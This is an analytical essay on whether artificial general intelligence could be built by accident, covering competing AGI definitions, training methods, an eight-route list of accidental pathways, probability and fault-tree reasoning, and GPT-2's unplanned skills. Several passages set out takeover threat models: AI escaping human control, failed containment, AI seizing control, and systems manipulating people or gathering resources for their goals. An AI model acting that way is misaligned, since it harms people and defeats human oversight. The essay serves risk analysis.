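# Could artificial general intelligence be built by accident? The argument, the evidence and the weight of the risk

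## General AI, how it is built, and where the worry about accident began

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. Most writing about its dangers assumes that whoever builds it will have meant to. A smaller body of work considers accidental development, in which people create AGI while pursuing some other aim, such as selling advertisements or trading shares, and therefore never guard against it. How plausible this seems depends a good deal on how one defines AGI and on how people build AI systems.

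### What counts as AGI

The definition above is a working one, and there are many others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and contrasted it with the narrow systems of the time, which each handled one kind of task. It drew on an earlier idea from Hutter and Shane Legg, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. Generality is then a matter of degree. Driving a car is a more general skill than playing chess, for example, and there is no set point at which a system stops being narrow and becomes general.

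AI companies define general AI differently. OpenAI's charter, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes, compares machines with people at "economically valuable work", whereas Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks". A system could conceivably meet the first definition but not the second. For example, it might keep accounts and write software well enough to replace many employees, yet be unable to learn a new card game from watching a few hands.

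*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how AI systems compare with a well-educated adult. It uses a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results, and splits intelligence into ten abilities worth 10% each. GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old, so the totals matter less than the unevenness of the scores. When a system is far better than most people at one thing and very bad at another, "about as well as a human" has no obvious meaning. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is also no agreement on which humans to compare a system with, on which tasks, or with how much time and what tools. It concludes that "human-level" is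 a sociological comparison, unfit to serve as a theoretical definition.

The choice of definition can change whether current systems count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks one strong claim against five families of definition: that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under the families based on a ladder of capability levels, human psychometrics or efficiency at learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence about replaced workers. The individual results deserve little weight because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, but the disagreement among them is harder to dismiss. Aguilera Briones also gives a reason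 to expect the disagreement to last: whoever sets the definition determines when somebody can announce that AGI has arrived, and company valuations and regulation depend on that timing.

All these definitions concern what a system can do, and none mentions what its builder intended, so AGI that nobody intended is at least a coherent idea. Because the definition is disputed, people may also never agree on which AGI came first, which makes any claim about "the first AGI" vague.

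### How developers build a present-day model

Developers train a modern AI model instead of writing its rules by hand. They set up a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths to improve the network's outputs. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a finished model consists almost entirely of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that more than 100 experts published in February 2026, gives image recognition as an example. The first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes without a programmer specifying what an edge is, and deeper layers combine those into faces or objects.

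The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. The developer feeds the network a huge body of text, and the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a computer program.

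Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, is the usual measure of scale. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For a network that uses all its weights on every piece of text, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word-pieces in the training text)

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion word-pieces of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. Computation on this scale is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford.

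A pretrained model continues text, and doesn't reliably do what people ask. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers change that. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers use this method to train models to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, and reason better in mathematics and programming. According to the same survey, gains came largely from bigger models and more data until early 2025, and have since come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use.

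A model on its own only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, by wrapping it in ordinary software. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes out an action, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop runs until the model's output marks the job as finished or somebody stops it. This software can be quite short, so a firm that could never train a leading model can still build an agent around one.

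Such a firm can rent access to a model over the internet or download one. Some developers publish a model's trained numbers, called open weights, which anyone can then run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open weights with significant benefits, particularly for people with fewer resources. But nobody can recall a model after publication, users can remove its safeguards more easily, and it may run where no one is monitoring it.

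The survey covers "general-purpose AI", a much looser category than AGI, which can include models that are nowhere near AGI. The survey counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several tasks.

### Why people fear AGI without precautions

The argument about accidents assumes that AGI is dangerous if its builders skip the precautions, which include testing for dangerous abilities, training for safe conduct, security, monitoring and readiness to stop. The usual case for this premise starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that essentially any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A system therefore does not acquire decent aims just by becoming more intelligent. Everitt and colleagues add that some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying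 in operation, are useful for very different goals. An AI could therefore harm people without malice. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) argues that people need scarce resources to live, and an AI may have other uses for those resources. The bleakest statement of the case is *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on this danger for many years. It argues that human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, and that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved. Using evidence up to December 2025, it concluded that existing systems lacked the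 capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas. Someone who rejects the premise altogether has no reason to worry about accidental AGI in particular, and the argument about accidents offers no support for the premise.

### Yudkowsky's button

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press) while working at the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. When the book came out, few other works besides his chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), treated the subject at length. His draft, Yudkowsky (2006), opens by claiming that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it".

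Few people would press a button that they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe, he reasons, so the case to fear is someone who presses it confident that it does something else. This could happen if researchers build AI by accumulating algorithms that work, much as natural selection accumulated mutations that worked. They would end up with an intelligent program that none of them deeply understands, and a vague, mistaken confidence that it will be friendly. In his account, ignorance is not deadly if people know that they are ignorant. Later in the chapter, he argues that the better the computers, the less a researcher needs to understand to build an AI, since natural selection produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of brute computation and no understanding.

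The AI researchers in this story intend to build an intelligent program and succeed, but they don't understand what they have built and are wrong about its motives. Yudkowsky even expected AI to arrive through tremendous effort by parties set on building it. Another scenario in the chapter is closer to an accident. In it, someone who could easily be writing advertising software builds a button without much caring what it does, because they don't think it is powerful enough to hurt them.

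The description of researchers who don't understand what they have built is still largely accurate, even at the well-funded leading laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI is hard to manage partly because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and the inner workings of models remain poorly understood.

### The eight routes of 2015

On 1 November 2015 a user of LessWrong, a web forum much concerned with AI risk, put something closer to the question of accident. hairyfigment (2015), in *AI origin question*, asked how AGI might plausibly come into existence "in the absence of smart people specifically working on AI safety", and offered eight routes in no precise order:

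1. A better version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.
2. A program that writes Google text advertisements for people to click on.
3. The same for spam.
4. A program that trades on the stock market or maximises some other measure of profit, perhaps with or against similar programs.
5. A program that makes viral music videos, generating both the pictures and the music.
6. An artificial programmer.
7. A program that searches huge amounts of data for threats to national security.
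8. Uploads, meaning working copies of human brains that run on computers.

Strictly, the question is about missing safety work and doesn't specify whether the builders intend to make AGI. Someone who copies a human brain presumably knows that the result may be a general mind. But the first seven are products or government tools that people would want for their own sake, and a team could work on any of them without thinking about AGI.

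The advertising, spam, trading and video programs worried hairyfigment because each would seem to have a formally specified goal, such as a count of clicks or a sum of money. In the long term, a system could satisfy such a goal with no human beings around. In the short term, it would have to manipulate people to some degree, since somebody has to click or buy. That skill is dangerous, but the makers of an advertising program would see its improvement as success, with no cause for suspicion, because they built the program to influence people.

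The point about suspicion has held up better than the point about goals. In 2015 it was natural to picture a program built to maximise one number. Language models don't start out that way, because pretraining gives them a wide range of abilities without setting a target for something like clicks. But reinforcement learning does give them a single number to maximise whenever the reward is a sales figure or a click rate. A person or organisation that builds AI for another purpose, with no plan to reach AGI, might well choose such a reward.

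Also in November 2015, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classified the ways an AI might become dangerous by cause and by whether the trouble starts before or after release. One of the causes is "by mistake", which Yampolskiy used to mean poor design (bugs, badly weighted objectives, goals at odds with human values). The scheme has no separate category for an AI that turns out more capable than its developer intended, although he remarked in passing that artificial accountants might bring down the economy.

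### Who was trying then, and who is trying now

The list of eight routes made most sense if nobody credible was building AGI on purpose, and hairyfigment, who wrote it, roughly believed that. When a commenter predicted that AGI would come from people trying to build it, hairyfigment answered that those then trying "seem like kooks", sometimes with academic connections but without much support from respectable people. This was a little unfair even then, because DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before, openly wanted to build general intelligence. But few others of any standing did, and hairyfigment conceded that conditions at the time might have influenced the list too much.

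Those conditions no longer hold. MIRI now describes the stated goal of the world's leading AI companies as AI general enough to do anything a human can do. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*, from ZN.UA, says that in August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might create an internal AGI-level system by the end of the year. A Chinese report from September, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, says OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to AGI, a figure that is hard to interpret without an agreed definition of AGI. The discussion has since moved on to superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. The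 Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that the US government has begun to set up a system for policing developers of "superintelligence".

Companies like OpenAI are deliberate developers, organisations whose stated or evident aim is to build AGI. Their existence greatly weakens the claim that the world's first AGI may be an accident, because an accident would now have to happen before some of the richest laboratories on Earth succeed. Two of the eight routes, the better assistant and the artificial programmer, have become products that those laboratories sell. Deliberate developers do much less to weaken the claim that some later AGI may come from people who neither aim at it nor guard against it. If anything, they make that easier, because an advertiser or a trading firm can rent their general models, or download them where the weights are open.

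## What counts as accidental, and the argument in five premises

In ordinary speech, a trading firm that stumbles on AGI has had an accident, and so has a laboratory that builds AGI on purpose and loses control of it. They made quite different mistakes, though, and different warnings would have helped them. Three questions tell such cases apart:

- Did the developers aim at AGI?
- Did they understand its dangers?
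- Did they know when they had reached it?

Only the question about aim decides whether the development was accidental. The other two matter because their answers affect whether anyone takes precautions, and those answers can differ even when the aim is the same. In Yudkowsky's story of the button, for example, the researchers wanted an intelligent program and knew they had one, but were wrong about its dangers.

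### Four developers

| Developer | Aimed at AGI? | Understood the dangers? | Knew it had arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm whose program becomes general | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Laboratory that passes the mark sooner than it expected | Yes | Perhaps | Not at first |
| Company that says it only builds products but pays for ever more general models | Disputed | Perhaps | Perhaps |
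| Hobbyist who copies a published method | Depends on the motive | Probably not | Perhaps |

The trading firm is the clearest case of accidental development. A commenter on hairyfigment's list of eight routes thought trading gave the strongest incentive towards generality, because the stock market contains so many kinds of company. A program that writes advertisements about nanotechnology only needs an interesting story, whereas one that buys shares in a nanotechnology company has to work out whether the company's plans are realistic. The commenter added that an incentive doesn't solve the problem. If the program became general, the firm would see its profits rise and would have no obvious reason to check whether the program could also break into other people's computers.

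The laboratory aimed at AGI, so its case isn't one of accidental development, however unready it turns out to be. A laboratory could still miss the AGI it was looking for. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its largest investors, had trouble agreeing on how to tell whether AGI had been reached. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), their agreement of October 2025 let OpenAI declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to confirm it. Confirmation would have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of its rights to OpenAI's research. In April 2026 the two companies dropped this arrangement and put fixed dates in the contract instead.

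In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has shifted since it was used only in technical papers.

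Testing doesn't settle the matter either, because the result can depend heavily on the software around the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, agents explore unfamiliar environments and have to infer the goals. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The weights were the same both times. This is only one test, and a high score on it doesn't make a system general. But a developer who had tried only the standard setup would have badly underestimated what the model could do, and a customer who added a better memory might have got a much more capable system than the one they bought.

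A company might say it only builds an office assistant, yet pay for a more general model every year because customers want the assistant to read contracts, then to repair spreadsheets, then to negotiate with suppliers. The company's description of itself doesn't count for much, because an aim can be evident without being stated, and spending is decent evidence of one. Generality is the company's aim if it would keep paying for it even when a narrower model did the office work equally well. Otherwise, generality is a side effect of what the company wants. Outsiders can rarely find out which is true, and the company's managers may disagree among themselves, so I expect some cases to stay undecided.

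Whether a hobbyist is a deliberate developer depends on their motive. One who copies a published method to see whether they can get AGI running at home is deliberate, even if small and perhaps careless. They would lack that aim, like the trading firm, if they copied the method to get better opponents for a video game. Carelessness or a small budget is easily mistaken for a lack of aim, which makes accidental development look more common than it is.

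### Accidental creation and accidental harm

Most writing about "AI accidents" is about harm that nobody wanted, whether or not anybody wanted the system. Grace (2020) gives the usual categories in *Misalignment and misuse*. A disaster is misuse if the people involved wanted the bad outcome, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if those in power did not want it but it happened through error. Grace doubts that the categories help much with particular scenarios. For instance, an AI might give a group of people exactly what they want at the expense of distant or future resources they don't care about.

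All three categories describe how a bad outcome came about, not how the system came to exist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers accidentally flipped a plus to a minus in the reward while training a version of GPT-2, an early language model. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible, and the researchers were asleep until the training had finished. They had meant to build the model, so only the result was accidental. If the trading firm's program became general and a thief stole it to commit extortion, the creation would be accidental and the harm deliberate. The program might also become general and do no harm at all.

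Grey and Segerie use "accident" more narrowly, for harm that occurs although the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. They use "indifference" for cases where a company knows the risk and goes ahead. Their example is Ford, which discovered that the Pinto's fuel tank would explode in rear-end collisions and calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. A trading firm that negligently failed to test its program for dangerous abilities doesn't fit either description very well, because it didn't follow reasonable practices and didn't know the risk.

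The best-known complaint about the word "accident" is that it excuses the negligence of the people who developed and deployed the technology. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that they should have known better and that some of them almost certainly did. Krueger also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most of the risk is "structural", like climate change, because people are somewhat selfish and will accept a bit of risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. A later note on the post says the main target is the habit of treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

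Several commenters replied that people often get blamed for accidents. Rohin Shah gave the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX as an example, and Steven Byrnes gave the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where a presidential commission with "accident" in its name assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation the word roughly means an unplanned and undesired loss, and that aircraft engineers take such losses very seriously. But Olivier Coutu pointed out that people who work in road safety are moving away from the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

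Shah also thought "structural" might excuse people more than "accident" does, because it implies that the fault lay with the structure rather than with anyone in particular. Krueger said this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers leads people to think the solution is for developers to be more careful, when the incentives push them towards less caution. Someone suggested "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger answered that a researcher who doesn't feel reckless at work would conclude the warning was meant for others.

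The replies seem right to me about the meaning of the word. "It was an accident" usually denies intent and leaves open how much blame is due, so a trading firm could develop AGI by accident and still be grossly negligent. But part of the objection survives. Krueger wrote in the comments that "A known side-effect is not an accident", which is a problem for the company with the office assistant. It may want only a better assistant, but if its engineers can see that the purchases lead to AGI, they can hardly claim surprise when it arrives. The company still counts as developing AGI without aiming to, but it has much less of an excuse than the trading firm, and the excuse gets weaker for everyone as warnings about AGI become more common.

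The other part concerns incentives. If competition leads both an advertising firm and a laboratory that wants AGI to skip the same safety tests, it isn't clear why it matters which of them was aiming at AGI. The distinction is useful only if a developer's aim affects something else, such as how many precautions it takes or how closely others watch it. Anyone who argues that accidental development is a special danger has to show such an effect.

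### AI with larger effects than its makers expected

A taxonomy from the same year has a category that seems to fit accidental AGI. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the ways AI could harm a whole society, first by whether a unified group, such as a company, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If one is, they ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society and, if so, whether the creators also expected a substantial risk and intended any harm. Harm from a technology whose creators expected no major impact is classed as "bigger than expected". The examples include a lab leak, a surprisingly addictive open-source product and a research prototype that somebody repurposes.

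Two short stories illustrate the category. In one, a social media company generates a huge amount of artificial hate speech to train software to detect it. The collection leaks, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse it as "scientifically proven insults". In the other, a company makes a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. It does well in a six-month trial, so the company releases a free version, which more than half of people in their twenties come to use regularly. The bot often advises users to distance themselves from the source of their stress. Because whole groups of friends receive the same advice, many of them leave their jobs or universities together. The trial did not include groups of friends, so it could not have revealed this.

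Neither system in these stories is more capable than its makers believed. Its makers misjudged how far its effects would spread, whereas the makers of an accidental AGI misjudge what it can do. Either error can occur without the other. An advertising company might expect its new program to transform the economy without suspecting that the program is general. Critch and Russell would then put any harm under "worse than expected", their category for technology that was supposed to have a large effect and turned out badly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, a later survey of ways AI might kill everyone, describes their scheme as based on whether anyone intended to cause harm, which is different from whether anyone intended to build AGI.

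The point about trials does carry over. The chatbot's makers tested it carefully but drew the wrong conclusion, because the danger arose under conditions they hadn't tested. A trading firm could make the same mistake by testing its program only on trades.

Critch and Russell also have a category for harm where no single group is accountable for the technology. They criticise Yampolskiy's earlier classification for presuming that a system's creators share one intention, when many systems with different makers and purposes may be involved. The question "did the developers aim at AGI?" has the same weakness. If general ability arose in a network of agents from a hundred companies, there might be no single group of developers to ask. One could still call the result accidental, since none of the companies aimed at it, but it would be hard to say which of them should have taken the precautions.

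### The argument

With "accidental" restricted to aim, the argument that this is a major danger needs five premises:

1. General ability can arise as a by-product of work on something else.
2. Developers without the aim will have the means to produce it, either before anyone else does or before the world has defences against it.
3. These developers take fewer precautions than deliberate developers do.
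4. Nobody notices what they have made in time to add the missing precautions.
5. AGI without precautions carries a serious chance of catastrophe.

Hence a substantial share of the total risk from AI comes from accidental development.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if every premise is true. The premises support the claim that accidental development is dangerous, but its share of the risk also depends on how dangerous deliberate development is. Let A be the chance of a catastrophe from accidental development and D the chance of one from deliberate development. If both are fairly small, the accidental share is roughly A ÷ (A + D). If A is 1%, accidents account for half of the risk when D is also 1%, but less than a twentieth when D is 20%. So someone who is very worried about the leading laboratories should, other things being equal, think that accidents make up a smaller share of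 the danger. Premise 5 can't raise the share much either, since a deliberate developer may skip precautions too.

### Five premises joined by "and", many routes joined by "or"

All five premises have to hold, so the argument can't be more probable than its weakest premise, and it is usually a good deal less probable than that. The chance that they all hold is

P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

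If someone gave each factor 70%, which sounds fairly confident, the product would be about 17%.

The word "given" matters because each premise has to be judged as if the earlier ones were true. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 blog post, quotes Yudkowsky's warning about forecasts that multiply the chances of several stages. The post's example is Nate Silver's low estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages by his existing view of Trump, when he should have imagined how that view would change after Trump won the early ones. A reader could make the same mistake with premise 4, which may look doubtful on its own because plenty of people are watching for dangerous AI. Testing and monitoring are themselves precautions, so if premise 3 is true, the developer has done less of both and is less likely to notice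 what it has made.

Premise 1 has a different structure, because there are many ways to satisfy it. An assistant might become general, or a trading program, or an artificial programmer, and one success is enough. Engineers draw this kind of structure as a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and the events that could bring it about underneath, and they join the events with an AND gate where all of them are necessary and an OR gate where any one will do. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for a related danger, an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans and then seizes control. Six conditions sit under AND gates:

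- Such a takeoff is possible.
- Somebody creates the initial AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The creation of the initial AI has an OR gate below it, with branches for AGI, an AI specialised in improving itself, copies of the human brain and a few others. One branch allows for AGI that comes from a network of AIs, as in the idea that the internet might "wake up".

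Barrett and Baum's model requires a project in which humans build the AI, since it won't "spontaneously materialize out of thin air", but the project needn't aim to build AGI. Accidental development fits most naturally in the part of the tree about making goals safe. They list five ways for a given approach to safety to fail: nobody attempts it, the theory is flawed, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. A developer who doesn't know it is building AGI will probably fail by making no attempt, while a deliberate developer may make a serious attempt and still fail in any of the other four ways. This is one reason to doubt that accidents account for most of the total risk, even if premise 3 is entirely correct.

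Engineers also use fault trees to find "minimal cut sets", which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes as the smallest combinations of events sufficient for the failure. For accidental AGI, each combination consists of one route together with everything that premises 2 to 5 require. Adding a ninth route to a list of eight adds a combination, but premises 2 to 5 must still hold, and for the same developer. Suppose trading programs are the most likely to become general, hobbyists take the fewest precautions, and spam programs are the hardest for outsiders to notice. Each premise then has a good example, yet there may be no developer for whom they all hold.

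Long lists also inflate confidence. All eight routes rely on general ability arising from work on something else, so they are not independent. If they were, and each had a 5% chance of leading to AGI, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that general ability can arise this way at all with the methods people use, and that if it can, each route independently has a 50% chance of leading to AGI. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now just under 10%, and adding routes could never raise it above 10%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. One check is to imagine that seven of the routes have failed and ask how plausible the eighth still looks. If the reasons for their failure would also apply to the eighth, the routes are mostly versions of the same idea.

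Lists of alternatives don't always exaggerate. In the passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes, Yudkowsky also describes the error of forgetting that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Daniel Kahneman on experiments in which people tended to overestimate the probability that several things would all happen and to underestimate the probability that at least one would. In both cases they started from the probability of a single event and did not adjust far enough. A reader who trusts intuition may therefore assign too high a probability to the chain of five premises and too low a probability to the list of routes, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

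### Two versions of premise 2

Premise 2 is an "either ... or" statement, and each half leads to a different argument. In the first-arrival version, the world's first AGI may be built by accident. This requires a developer who isn't aiming at AGI to build it before every developer who is. In the later-arrival version, some AGI after the first may come from people who neither aim at it nor guard against it. The means to build it would have to reach such people before the world has defences that would make their lack of precautions harmless.

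In the first-arrival version, premises 1 and 2 are in tension. Manfred, who commented on the list of eight routes in 2015, argued that if we knew enough about AI to make those programs general by mistake, we would know enough to make an AGI on purpose. The easier it is for general ability to arise as a by-product, the sooner somebody who wants it should succeed. hairyfigment replied by asking how we had got that knowledge, and whether nobody had used it to make a lot of money before anyone could tell that it was enough for AGI. This is a fair reply, because a commercially useful method might be enough for AGI for some time before anyone realises it, and during that time the people using it will mostly be after money. But the reply holds only if people trying to build AGI overlook the method or are slow to try it, and there were far fewer such people in 2015 than there are now.

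The first-arrival version also becomes permanently false if a deliberate developer builds AGI first. If Brockman is right about GPT-6 Astra, that happened in September 2026. Under a stricter definition of AGI, the question is still open, though the accident would have to happen soon.

The later-arrival version holds even if the laboratories succeed, and their success may even supply the means. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) gives an early form of the idea. Dr Good spends years testing an AI to make sure that its behaviour is stable and beneficial, while Dr Amoral skips the testing to finish first. The hope was that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr Good. That doesn't help much if AI research is open, because Dr Good's team may discover the basic principles and hold off on using them, only for Dr Amoral to read the results and use them anyway. Dr Amoral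 is deliberately building AI without precautions, but the mechanism applies equally to someone who reads the same results and only wants a better advertising program.

Open weights make the copying easier still, and they raise a question about what counts as building AGI. A firm that downloads a finished AGI and sets it to trading shares has used somebody else's AGI, so any disaster would be a case of careless use, not accidental development. A firm that downloads an almost general model, adds a memory and a set of tools, and ends up with a general system has developed AGI without aiming to. In practice the two firms may do nearly the same thing. The later-arrival version is therefore hard to separate from the broader worry that powerful AI will reach careless people, and much of its plausibility comes from that worry.

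It also has a burden that the first-arrival version lacks, because a later AGI would appear among people who have studied AGI and may have AGI of their own. Barrett and Baum include "AI enforcement" among the ways to contain a dangerous AI, meaning that other AIs prevent it from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity. They note that this works only if those AIs are motivated and able to stop it, and that the first AI might have to be designed for the task. An advertising firm's accidental AGI would be much less frightening if thousands of well-guarded systems were already as capable and ready to shut it down. If those systems were unsafe, the accidental AGI might still cause a disaster, but it would be a small part of a much larger problem.

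## Can a system built for one purpose become general?

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and have kept improving, but none has learned a second skill. So a system doesn't become general just by getting very good at one task. Early language models were also trained on a single task, predicting the next word, yet they learned some translation, arithmetic and question answering. Premise 1, that general ability can arise as a by-product of work on something else, depends on why the two cases turned out differently.

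### How one task can teach many skills

The main reason is that text is far more varied than chess. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the error that pretraining reduces is a penalty based on that probability:

penalty = −log(probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next)

With natural logarithms, a word that the model gave a 50% chance costs 0.69, and one that it gave a 1% chance costs 4.6.

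Suppose the training text includes thousands of invoices. Most of the words on an invoice are easy to predict, but the total is hard. The network could memorise the totals in its training text, but each memorised total helps with only one invoice. It could learn that totals often end in 0 or 9, which reduces the penalty a little. Or it could learn to add up the lines above, which reduces the penalty a lot. Addition also helps to predict league tables, school textbooks and recipes scaled up for eight people, so all of these strengthen the connections that add numbers, even if the developer has no interest in arithmetic.

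This works only if the examples are too varied for the network to memorise, but similar enough underneath that one skill helps with many of them. The network must also be large enough to hold the skill. And there must be no shortcut that does nearly as well, because a network that found one would have little penalty left to push it towards learning the skill.

Text has a further advantage because people often write down a task next to its answer. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues collected examples from web pages, such as a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A model that predicts the word after "in French:" is translating. They explain that a system built for one task estimates p(output | input), while a general system has to estimate p(output | input, task). Ordinary language can state the task along with the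 input, and the answer is then more text to predict. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore perfectly perform every task demonstrated in it.

No real model predicts perfectly, so we can't tell from the argument which skills a model will learn, or how well. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training.

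### Which of the eight routes have varied tasks?

A spam filter meets these conditions poorly because it sorts messages into only two piles and can get nearly all of them right by recognising suspicious links, senders and phrases. The spam-writing program on hairyfigment's list has a somewhat richer task, and so does the program that writes advertisements, since people advertise every kind of product. But a lurid headline attracts clicks for almost any product, so a program that has learned this shortcut gains little from understanding what it advertises.

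Trading gives a program a strong incentive to become general, as a commenter on the list argued, but the program learns very little from each trade. It could interpret a mining company's geological survey correctly, buy the shares, and lose money because interest rates rose that afternoon. Profit is a single noisy number, whereas a language model in training gets a correction at every word. A program would need an enormous number of trades to learn geology from profits alone, and it can make money from small regularities in prices without knowing any geology. If a trading firm's program ever becomes general, the most likely reason is that the firm started with a general language model and trained it further on trading.

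The artificial programmer is probably the best candidate of the eight. Software calculates payrolls, schedules trains and simulates weather, so a system that writes all of it would need some knowledge of each. Customers describe what they want in ordinary language, and automatic tests give fairly exact feedback with little effort. A better assistant has a task at least as varied, since users may ask it about anything, but advice about a divorce is much harder to grade than a program. Uploads don't depend on transfer between tasks, because a faithful copy of a human brain would be general before anyone trained it.

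A firm that wants an AI programmer or assistant for its own use would normally build on a model from a developer that is trying to create general AI. Most of the system's generality would then come from people who intended it, and the firm might add only the last part. This is much more plausible than a trading program becoming general from scratch, but it mainly supports the later-arrival version of the argument.

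### GPT-2 and the French it wasn't meant to learn

GPT-2 was an early test of whether training on varied text produces varied skills. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, taken from about 8 million web pages. To find pages that people considered worthwhile, the researchers followed links from Reddit posts that had received at least three points from users. They trained models of four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion weights, and then gave them standard tests they had not been specifically trained for.

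GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on questions about a passage of text, against about 89 for humans. Three of the four baseline systems did no better, although their developers had trained them on more than 127,000 example questions and answers. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the test came out after the researchers had stopped collecting web pages for GPT-2's training data. But the model often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

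It did much worse on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30% to 50%. Size helped, though, as the largest model answered 5.3 times as many of these questions correctly as the smallest.

GPT-2's ability to translate surprised Radford and colleagues because they had deliberately filtered out web pages that weren't in English. A later check found only about 10 megabytes of French in the training text, roughly 500 times less than researchers normally used for this task. GPT-2 still translated French into English better than several systems built to learn translation without matched examples, although the best such system scored about three times as high. From English to French, it did slightly worse than a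 program that swapped each word for its dictionary equivalent.

GPT-2's developers hadn't planned for it to acquire its skill in French and had, if anything, tried to prevent it. But they wanted to build a more general system, not a narrow product. Their paper opens with the complaint that existing systems are "narrow experts".

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

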